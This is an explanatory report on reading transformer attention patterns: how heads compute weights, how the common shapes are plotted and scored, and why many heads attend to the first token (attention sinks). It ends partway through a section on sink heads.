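# Attention patterns as an interpretability tool: how to read them, what the common shapes mean, and where reading fails

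## What is an attention pattern, and how does a head compute one?

An attention pattern is a table of numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes while processing a text. The transformer handles the text as a sequence of small pieces. Each piece has a row in the table, which lists how much that piece draws on each piece it has access to, as shares that add up to 1. A component called an attention head produces the table, and large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, each producing its own table for the same text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, plot these tables to see which pieces of text a head connects.

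Attention patterns are appealing partly because each entry belongs to a particular pair of tokens. By contrast, a single number in most of the vectors inside a transformer means nothing on its own, because one could rotate the vector, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Spacing affects how the text is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of this field's vocabulary, gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is typically one token when a space precedes it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. It stands for no word and never changes, but it has its own row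 and column in every attention pattern.

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A typical layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a prediction, which in most language models is of the next token. In a standard transformer, only the heads move information from one position to another, so anyone asking how a model connects two words looks at the heads first.

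### From queries and keys to weights

At each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first attends to the second. A token's value holds the information that the head moves to the tokens attending to it.

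For each pair of positions the head computes an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the query token (the one that attends), $j$ is the position of the key token (the one it attends to), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues added the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. They suspected that large scores leave the next step almost no gradient to learn from, so they scaled the scores down.

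A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens in the process. The causal mask ensures this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The head then applies the softmax function to each row of scores:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The sum runs over all positions $m$. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is 0, masked pairs get no weight, and the remaining weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. The attention pattern is the table of all the $A_{ij}$, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns for a text of $n$ tokens. In this report, "score" means the number before softmax and "weight" means the number after it, but the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses "attention score" for the weight.

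Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Textbooks usually write the calculation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. This formula leaves out the multiplication by $W_O$, which comes afterward.

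### A worked example

This example uses four tokens: a BOS token, "Mary", "saw" and "herself". The vectors below are invented. Queries and keys have four entries each, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. Values have two entries each.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mary | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| saw | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0) |
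| herself | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The query of "herself" has dot products of 2, 6, 0 and 0 with the four keys. Halving them gives scores of 1, 3, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 1 and 1, which sum to 24.80, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.04. (Without the halving, "Mary" would have taken 0.98.) The same steps for the other three queries complete the pattern:

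| Query token | BOS | Mary | saw | herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0 |
| herself | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For "herself" the weighted sum of values is 0.11 × (0, 0) + 0.81 × (1, 2) + 0.04 × (3, 0) + 0.04 × (0, 1), or about (0.93, 1.66). If $W_O$ places these two numbers in the third and fourth entries of a four-entry residual stream, the head adds (0, 0, 0.93, 1.66) to the vector for "herself". Most of this addition comes from "Mary", and a later layer could use it to determine whom the pronoun refers to.

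The first row would be the same for any vectors, because the first token can attend only to itself. The weights are also relative. "Mary" gives BOS a weight of 0.88 when the only other option is "Mary" itself, and adding the same constant to every score in a row would not change its weights.

### Causal and bidirectional models

In the third row, the mask blocked the highest score, the 2 between the query of "saw" and the key of "herself". In a bidirectional model, which has no such mask, "herself" would take a weight of 0.47. The best-known bidirectional model is BERT, which Google researchers built to represent text for tasks such as classification and question answering. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that a left-to-right restriction hurts such tasks because the words that settle a meaning often come later.

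Without the causal mask, a model can't be trained on ordinary next-token prediction, because in a stack of layers each word could indirectly "see itself" and the prediction would be trivial. Devlin and colleagues therefore picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a special mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. The upper right triangle of a causal pattern is zero by construction, while a BERT pattern can have weight anywhere. BERT's first token is a special classification token that can gather information from the whole text, whereas the BOS token in a causal model can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever follows. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 patterns per text, and the larger version gives 384.

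### Where a head attends and what it moves

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas shows that a head's four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the part built on $W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit and the part built on $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from the attended token to the attending one. They justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which you run a model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified models they studied, which have no feed-forward layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens if layer normalization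 is ignored.

A plotted pattern shows the result of the QK circuit but not of the OV circuit. If the value of "Mary" in the example above were (−1, −2) instead of (1, 2), the weights and the plot would stay the same, but the weighted sum for "herself" would become (−0.69, −1.58), nearly the opposite of what it was. Similarly, BOS receives 0.11 of the attention but contributes nothing to the sum, because its value is zero.

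Elhage and colleagues describe an odd error that can occur because the QK and OV circuits work separately. Consider a head in a one-layer model that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" each time, because what it moves depends only on "keep" and not on the word that is attending. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. An attention plot would show a bright square where "in" attends to "keep", but it would not show which words the head makes more likely, so the error would not be visible.

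*Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a proposal for more readable transformers, describes the QK side as "already legible" and the OV side as "the opaque half". "Already legible" slightly overstates how readable the QK side is. A plot shows the pattern the QK circuit produced on one text, but not the rule that produced it, which is in the weight matrices. After the first layer, that rule operates on vectors to which earlier heads have added information from other positions, so a later head's pattern depends partly on the OV circuits of earlier heads.

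### How position enters

The score formula does not use word order. Li (2026) explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that without a mask or some added signal, shuffling the input only shuffles the output, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and BERT encode position with learned absolute position vectors. The model learns one vector $p_i$ for each position and adds it to the token's own vector $e_i$ before the first layer, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. The first-layer attention score then expands into four terms, one of which, $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j$, depends on the two positions but not on the tokens. The position vectors also enter the residual stream, where the OV circuit can copy them like any other content. The drawback is that the model learns a fixed number of position vectors, so it has no usable vector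 for positions past the last one.

Most later models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position: $m\theta$ for a query at position $m$, $n\theta$ for a key at position $n$. It adds nothing to the residual stream, and the values usually stay unrotated. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the angles affects the score, which contains $q_m^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k_n$, where $R$ is the rotation. Given the same queries and keys, tokens at positions 3 and 5 therefore get the same score as tokens at 103 and 105. Each pair rotates at its own speed, some fast enough to distinguish neighbouring tokens and others slow enough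 to track long distances. Su and colleagues list a decay of dependency with distance among RoPE's properties, but Li points out that each pair's contribution rises and falls periodically, so a given head's scores need not shrink as tokens move apart. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use RoPE, and DeepSeek-V3 applies it to part of each query and key. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) reports that ModernBERT, a newer bidirectional model, uses RoPE in place of BERT's learned vectors.

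Some of the newest models drop explicit position signals from part of the network. Kimi K3, for instance, has none in its global attention layers, which it interleaves with recurrent layers that need less compute. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies how such hybrids represent token order, mainly in models whose local layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to the last $w$ tokens. If a layer averages roughly evenly over a window of 64, its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, and outputs 64 or more positions apart share none. Nearby positions therefore end up with similar vectors. The global heads can learn to favour that similarity, and so favour nearby tokens even though their score formula has no position term. The paper reports this preference for recent tokens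 in trained models of up to about 350 million parameters.

### Where the plots came from

Researchers were plotting attention before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a recurrent network that translated English into French. For each French word, it computed softmax weights over the English words, using scores from a small neural network instead of a dot product. They plotted the weights as greyscale grids, with French words as rows, English words as columns, and white for a weight of 1. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal because the two languages largely share a word order. Where the order differs, the bright squares moved off the diagonal: for "European Economic Area", the network attended to "Area" first to produce "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words. They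 took the grids to show which source words the network "considered more important". Even in this early case, that interpretation was only approximate, because the vector for each English word also summarised the rest of the sentence.

Vaswani and colleagues extended the practice to heads that relate words within one sentence, and suggested that this design could yield more interpretable models as a "side benefit". Their appendix plots heads from the fifth of the encoder's six layers. Several connect "making" to the later words "more difficult", which is possible because the encoder has no causal mask. Two others have sharply concentrated weights for the word "its" and are "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means finding what a pronoun refers to. The paper presents these examples as illustrations and does not test whether the heads do that job. Anyone who reads French and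 English can roughly check the earlier translation grids by seeing whether they match words to their translations, but there is no comparable reference for most heads that relate words within one sentence.

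## How are attention patterns plotted, read and scored?

Running one text through Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model from 2023, produces 1,024 attention patterns, one for each head. That is too many to study by eye, especially across a hundred texts. Researchers therefore score the patterns for a particular shape, then plot the highest-scoring ones. Both steps can mislead, especially on short texts.

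### Heatmaps, lines and thumbnails

The standard display is a heatmap, with one square for each pair of tokens and a stronger colour for a larger weight. Rows are queries and columns are keys, so a token's row shows where it attends and its column shows which tokens attend to it. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything from almost 0 to the number of tokens in the text.

Tools use different names for the two axes. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a popular interpretability library, calls the query position the "destination" and the key position the "source", which matches the direction information moves. mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide*, written for a similar library that runs on Apple's MLX framework, also plots queries as rows and keys as columns, but it calls the queries "source tokens" and the keys "target tokens". "Source" therefore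 refers to the key in TransformerLens and the query in mlxterp.

Another display prints the text twice and draws lines from each token in one copy to the tokens it attends to in the other. This is the attention-head view in BertViz, Jesse Vig's open-source tool for models such as BERT and GPT-2. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and heavier lines stand for larger weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) uses it to show GPT-2 heads that pick out list items, verbs or acronyms. The lines make it easy to follow one word, but they soon become tangled. A causal head that spreads its attention over a 50-token text produces 1,275 of them.

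BertViz has two other views, which *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) introduced together with the first. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which makes coarse shapes visible across the whole model. The neuron view breaks an attention weight down into the individual query and key entries that produced it.

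CircuitsVis, a library by Alan Cooney, combines thumbnails, a heatmap and the text. The TransformerLens tutorial uses it to display all 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small on a 33-token sentence. Hovering over a token colours the other tokens by how much attention they receive from it, and clicking locks the selection. The interactive display in mlxterp copies this design and has a switch to show which tokens attend to the selected one instead.

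All these displays show one text at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows what a head does across many texts by plotting queries and keys instead of weights. It runs many sentences through a model, collects each token's query and key in a given head, and reduces these 64-entry vectors to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA. Each head gets a scatterplot with queries in green and keys in pink, and a grid of these plots covers every head in the model.

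The plots are meant to place each query close to the keys it attends to. Attention weights depend on dot products, not distances, so Yeh and colleagues first adjust the vectors in ways that leave every weight unchanged. For example, adding the same vector to all the keys only adds a constant to each row of scores, so they can move the keys until their centre coincides with that of the queries. A query's nearest key may still come from a different sentence or, in GPT-2, from a later token that the causal mask blocks, so closeness indicates which keys a head would attend to if they were available.

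### Reading four small patterns

The matrices below show four invented heads on the text "The cat sat down", which is five tokens including the BOS token in front. In each matrix, the rows and columns both run BOS, "The", "cat", "sat", "down", and a dot marks a pair that the causal mask blocks.

$$\text{Diagonal: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .10 & .90 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .05 & .05 & .90 & \cdot & \cdot \\ .05 & .02 & .03 & .90 & \cdot \\ .04 & .02 & .02 & .02 & .90 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{First column: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .90 & .10 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .90 & .05 & .05 & \cdot & \cdot \\ .90 & .03 & .03 & .04 & \cdot \\ .90 & .02 & .02 & .03 & .03 \end{pmatrix}$$

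$$\text{Offset 1: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .90 & .10 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .05 & .90 & .05 & \cdot & \cdot \\ .05 & .02 & .90 & .03 & \cdot \\ .04 & .02 & .02 & .90 & .02 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Diffuse: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .50 & .50 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ .33 & .33 & .33 & \cdot & \cdot \\ .25 & .25 & .25 & .25 & \cdot \\ .20 & .20 & .20 & .20 & .20 \end{pmatrix}$$

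The heads are easiest to tell apart in the last row. The token "down" gives 0.90 of its attention to itself in the diagonal head, to BOS in the first-column head, and to "sat" in the offset-1 head. In the diffuse head, it gives 0.20 to each token. On a heatmap, the diagonal head would show a line from corner to corner, the first-column head a bright left edge, and the offset-1 head a line one square below the diagonal. The diffuse head would show a triangle that fades from top to bottom.

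The top rows are much less informative. The first row is the same in every causal pattern, including these four. The second row, for "The", is the same in the first-column head and the offset-1 head, because BOS is both the first token and the previous token.

It is best to rule out the things that can create or hide a shape before interpreting the shape. A sensible order is:

1. Check which axis holds the queries, and whether the model is causal or bidirectional.
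2. Read the list of tokens. Is there a BOS token, has the tokenizer split any words, and how long is the text?
3. Check whether the colour scale is linear or logarithmic, and what weight the strongest colour stands for.
4. Ignore the first row of a causal pattern, and don't read much into the next few.
5. Look at the first column and any other bright columns, and work out how much attention they leave for everything else.
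6. Look for a bright diagonal or a line parallel to it, and follow it to the bottom of the plot.
7. Look at the remaining bright squares and the tokens they connect, then repeat on other texts.

The last step matters most for isolated squares, because a single bright square is only one observation of a behaviour, whereas a line across two hundred rows is two hundred observations of it.

### Scores that sort heads

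The simplest scores average the weights along a shape. For a text of $n$ tokens, the mean weight on the diagonal, on the first column and at offset $\Delta$ are

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ii} \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{i1} \qquad S_\Delta = \frac{1}{n-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{n} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

The sum for $S_\Delta$ starts at row $\Delta+1$ because earlier tokens have nothing $\Delta$ places back. At offset 0 it equals $D$. The four invented heads score as follows:

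| Head | Diagonal | First column | Offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| First column | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Offset 1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Diffuse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Researchers turn a score into a label by choosing a threshold. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) labels a head as a sink head if at least 40% of its total attention goes to the BOS token, and uses the same threshold for diagonal heads. Since every row sums to 1, the share of the total equals the mean weight. To count as combining a sink with a line below the diagonal, a head must have at least 60% of its attention in the two parts together, with at least a tenth of that in the line. Another plot in the paper uses a 50% threshold for sink and diagonal heads.

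An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) score a whole model with one number, its sink rate, which is the share of heads whose mean attention weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being too sensitive to text length. On natural text, the sink rate was 77% for GPT2-XL, 97% for Mistral-7B and 99% for the base version of LLaMA3-8B. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also applies the 0.3 threshold to Mamba, which has no attention heads, by computing a matrix for each channel that plays the role of an attention pattern.

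A sink rate of 97% means that 97% of heads count as sink heads, not that 97% of the attention goes to the first token. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, even under a broad definition that covered the BOS token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in its passage. The median head gave sinks at least 90% of its attention for only 3.8% of query tokens. Nearly every head of this model counts as a sink head by Gu and colleagues' definition, yet most heads also attend to other tokens at least part of the time.

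*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores lines parallel to the diagonal by averaging $S_\Delta$ over many prompts, and calls the result the average slash score. The paper uses "attention score" to mean the weight after softmax. A head counts as "slash-dominant" at a given offset if its average slash score reaches the paper's threshold of 0.1, so a head can qualify even if nine tenths of its attention is elsewhere.

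An average also can't distinguish a head that gives 0.1 to the previous token every time from one that gives it 1.0 for every tenth token and nothing otherwise. *WavePrune* (2026) avoids this by counting rows instead of averaging them. Its definition requires nearly all tokens to put nearly all their weight at the chosen offset, and two tolerances set the thresholds for "nearly all". With a tolerance of 0.1 on the weight, every eligible row of the invented offset-1 head passes and no row of the diffuse head does, even on five tokens. However, the definition excludes heads that consistently give the previous token only part of their weight.

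Diffuse heads have no line to average along, so Súkeník and colleagues measure them by entropy, which is largest when a row's weights are all equal. They divide each row's entropy by the largest value possible for a row of that length, then average over rows. A perfectly uniform head scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as each token's attention concentrates on a single other token. The invented diagonal head scores 0.48, which is high for such a focused head, partly because the formula counts the first row, with its single weight, as fully uniform, and that row is one of only five in the average.

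Tools for browsing heads also use scores like these. In HeadVis, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, users can arrange heads on a scatterplot by any two measures.

### The uniform baseline

The diffuse head in the table above passes a threshold of 0.3 on all three scores, although it has no preference for any token. The cause is the causal mask. If a head attends uniformly, token $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to each of the $i$ tokens it can see, including itself and the first token. The mean weight is then the same on the diagonal and on the first column:

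$$D = F = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For five tokens this is 2.283 / 5 = 0.457, so the head would count as both a diagonal head and a sink head at a 40% threshold. For 256 tokens it is 6.124 / 256 = 0.024. A uniform head exceeds a 40% threshold on texts of up to six tokens, and a 30% threshold on texts of up to nine.

The mlxterp guide demonstrates its detector on the nine-word sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" with a threshold of 0.3, which is close to what a uniform head scores at that length. If each word is one token, a uniform head scores 0.314 and receives two labels. With a BOS token in front, it scores 0.293 and receives neither. The guide recommends long random sequences for detecting induction heads, which match the current token to its earlier occurrences, and the same precaution makes sense for the simpler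 shapes.

| Source | Text length (tokens) | Uniform head's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlxterp | 9, without BOS | 0.314 | 0.3 |
| Gu and colleagues | 64 | 0.074 | 0.3 |
| Súkeník and colleagues | 256, plus BOS | 0.024 | 0.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 6,000 | 0.0015 | 0.1 |

Using a long text is the simplest protection. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with strict thresholds, so they fix the length when comparing models. Sink rates measured on texts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even at the same threshold.

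Averaging only over later queries, which can attend to many tokens, also helps. The TransformerLens tutorial does this to find induction heads, using 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. It averages each head's attention weight on the token 49 places back, so only queries with at least 49 tokens before them count, and a head that attends uniformly would score about 0.014.

A third protection is to leave out the first few positions. Cheng and colleagues exclude all weights that involve positions 1 to 4, because early tokens tend to receive unusually large weights. This prevents a sink from being mistaken for an offset head. An offset head can also be mistaken for a sink. The invented offset-1 head scores 0.41 on the first column, because the first two rows contribute 1.90 of the 2.04 in the sum. On 256 tokens, those two rows would add less than 0.01 to the score.

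A small score can also be well above the baseline. Cheng and colleagues found slash scores of only about 0.001 at offsets above 1,000. A uniform head on 6,000 tokens would score about 0.00036 at offset 1,000, so 0.001 is nearly three times the baseline.

Lengthening the text does not fix every score. The mlxterp guide includes an example function for finding heads that concentrate on a few tokens. It counts the weights above 0.1 in each row and gives a higher score when there are fewer of them. On a 100-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores above 0.99, because none of its weights exceed 0.1 after the ninth row. The guide's suggested threshold is 0.7, so the function wrongly classifies this head as concentrated.

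Displays that colour tokens by the total attention they receive have a similar bias. Under uniform attention in the five-token example, BOS receives 2.28 and "down" receives 0.20, because more tokens can attend to BOS. Gu and colleagues divide each token's total by the number of tokens that can attend to it. This narrows the gap to 0.457 against 0.20 but doesn't close it, because early queries split their attention among fewer tokens.

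### What colours, averages and labels hide

A linear colour scale from 0 to 1 makes small weights invisible. In row 256 of a uniform pattern, each weight is about 0.004, so most of the plot looks blank. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 40% over two hundred tokens looks like a pure sink head, although the 40% could have a large effect on the output.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, plotted the same 256-token pattern on linear and logarithmic scales, and the logarithmic plot showed structure that was hard to see on the linear one. But a logarithmic scale makes the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 look as large as the step from 0.1 to 1, so a striking texture may consist of weights that add up to very little. It's useful to look at both plots.

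Averaging over heads can produce a pattern that no head has. In the mean of the invented diagonal and first-column heads, "down" attends to BOS and to itself with a weight of about 0.47 each, as if one head split its attention between them. The mlxterp guide shows the maximum over heads beside the mean. A high maximum shows that at least one head attends strongly to a given token, but not which head, and the rows of the maximum plot no longer sum to 1.

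Averaging over texts is safer for shapes that depend on position. A previous-token line falls on the same squares in every text of the same length, so it still shows in the average, and Cheng and colleagues plot averages to show shapes of this kind. But a head that connects verbs to their subjects has high weights on different squares in each sentence, so its average will look diffuse. Researchers have to line the texts up before averaging such patterns. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses eight prompts of 15 tokens each, built so that the names fall in matching positions.

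This is harder than it sounds because tokens are not words, and names differ in how many tokens they take. When "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", a previous-token head connects two parts of the same name, while elsewhere it connects neighbouring words. Likewise, "two tokens back" does not correspond to a fixed number of words. Although GPT-2 was not trained with a BOS token, the demo puts one before its prompts because the first token "is treated weirdly" and the model's behaviour is often more stable this way. Without it, the attention sink would fall on the first real word, and a reader might think that the word's meaning attracts the attention.

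Labels, like colours, can hide much of what a head attends to. Oskin divided the attention of each Mistral-7B head among twelve categories, such as the token itself, the previous token, tokens 2 to 8 places back, and content words at least 65 places back. With sinks excluded, the largest category held only 23% of the median head's attention. By Oskin's measure of purity, 1 of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The previous token was the largest category for 214 heads, but calling them all previous-token heads would ignore most of what many of them attend to.

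These counts depend on how wide the categories are. Overall, the heads of Mistral-7B clearly favour nearby tokens compared with uniform attention, even though distant content words were the largest category for 490 of them, nearly half. In passages this long, a head that spread its attention evenly would give about 85% of it to tokens at least 65 places back, because most tokens are that far back. Together, the heads gave such tokens only 36% of their non-sink attention (18% to content words and 17% to function words, both rounded).

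### Classifying patterns automatically

Hand-written scores detect only the shapes that somebody thought of. Alternatively, an algorithm can group similar patterns without being given a list of shapes. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) clustered BERT's heads without labels and described the main patterns as dense, vertical and diagonal. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* maps patterns so that similar ones are close together, which lets a user start from one head and look for others like it.

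Katzy and colleagues did this at the largest scale, by treating patterns as pictures. They adapted a masked autoencoder, an image model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and called the result AP-MAE. Each picture is the pattern of one head on 256 tokens of Java code, cut into patches of 32 by 32 weights. They left out the empty upper triangle and trained AP-MAE to reconstruct half of the remaining patches from the other half, so that it learns what attention patterns usually look like.

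The training data were 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Katzy and colleagues first took the logarithm of the weights, because otherwise a few very large weights dominated the training and corrupted the reconstructions. They used only patterns from correct predictions, in case wrong predictions came with abnormal patterns. AP-MAE transferred fairly well between models. On patterns from the 15-billion model, the version trained on the 3-billion model had a reconstruction error of 0.0095, compared with 0.0076 for the version trained on the 15-billion model.

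To find recurring shapes, Katzy and colleagues ran StarCoder2 on 11 tasks with 10,000 inputs each. In most tasks the model had to fill in a missing piece of code, such as a variable name, a number, an operator or a closing bracket. One task used random tokens as a control. AP-MAE turned each pattern into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped these lists separately for each head. Some clusters had familiar shapes, including bands near the diagonal, vertical lines and mixtures of the two. Others contained square blocks with bright diagonals, which the team believes nobody had documented before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so they may reflect the structure of the code.

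The clusters also contained some information about whether StarCoder2 was right, though the signal is weak for most uses. Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier for each task whose only input was the cluster each head's pattern fell into. Half of the examples were correct predictions and half were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier reached 55–60% for variable names, true/false values and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings with the largest model.

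Finally, they switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier and checked whether StarCoder2's predictions changed. The best result was for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, where switching off a small number of heads gave 271 more correct predictions out of 2,000, matching the 13.6% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The model had originally got exactly half of this test set wrong, so ordinary use would have a different mix of errors to fix and correct answers to spoil. For text strings, the best gain was 112 correct predictions. Switching off too many of these heads, typically a few hundred, made every correct prediction wrong, whereas switching off randomly chosen heads caused a more gradual decline.

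AP-MAE clusters shapes poorly when they vary in size. It put small and large versions of the square blocks into different clusters because it encodes each pattern as a whole rather than as an arrangement of smaller parts. Katzy and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, which scan an image for local features, might find such shapes more reliably and with less computation. They also present AP-MAE as a way to decide which heads deserve closer study, since a cluster shows that a pattern recurs but not what the head does with it.

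## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

The most common shape in causal language models is a bright first column, and it usually has little to do with what the first token means. Part of the reason is that softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. For example, a head that connects pronouns to names must still distribute all its attention when the current token is a comma, and whichever tokens it attends to will have their values added to the residual stream at the comma. Attending to a token that adds almost nothing lets the head leave the residual stream nearly unchanged.

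### From "null attention" to "attention sink"

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured where GPT-2 small attends in Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. They called this "null attention" because attention seemed to go to the first token by default when no other token was relevant.

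The name "attention sink" came from an engineering problem. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these take up more memory as a conversation gets longer. One way to limit this is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

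The first four tokens of a book can't contain much that helps predict its later chapters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

The reason is that deleting the first token removes its term from the softmax sum, which scales up every other weight in the row:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}$$

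In the invented first-column head from the previous section, "down" gave BOS a weight of 0.90 and the other four tokens 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. Removing BOS rescales those four weights to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The head was mostly idle, but now it adds a full-strength blend of the remaining tokens, and the same happens in many other heads at once.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why the sink is at the start. Every later token can attend to the first token, but only the tokens after a middle token can attend to that one, so training can more easily turn the first token into a sink. Llama-2-7B needed several initial tokens, with a perplexity of 11.88 when one was kept and 9.59 when four were. Xiao and colleagues attribute the need for several to the model's training data, in which nearly any token could land in the first position. When they trained a small model with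 the same learnable token in front of every sample, it needed only that token.

### A head that is usually idle

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a head that uses a sink, found in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to BOS.

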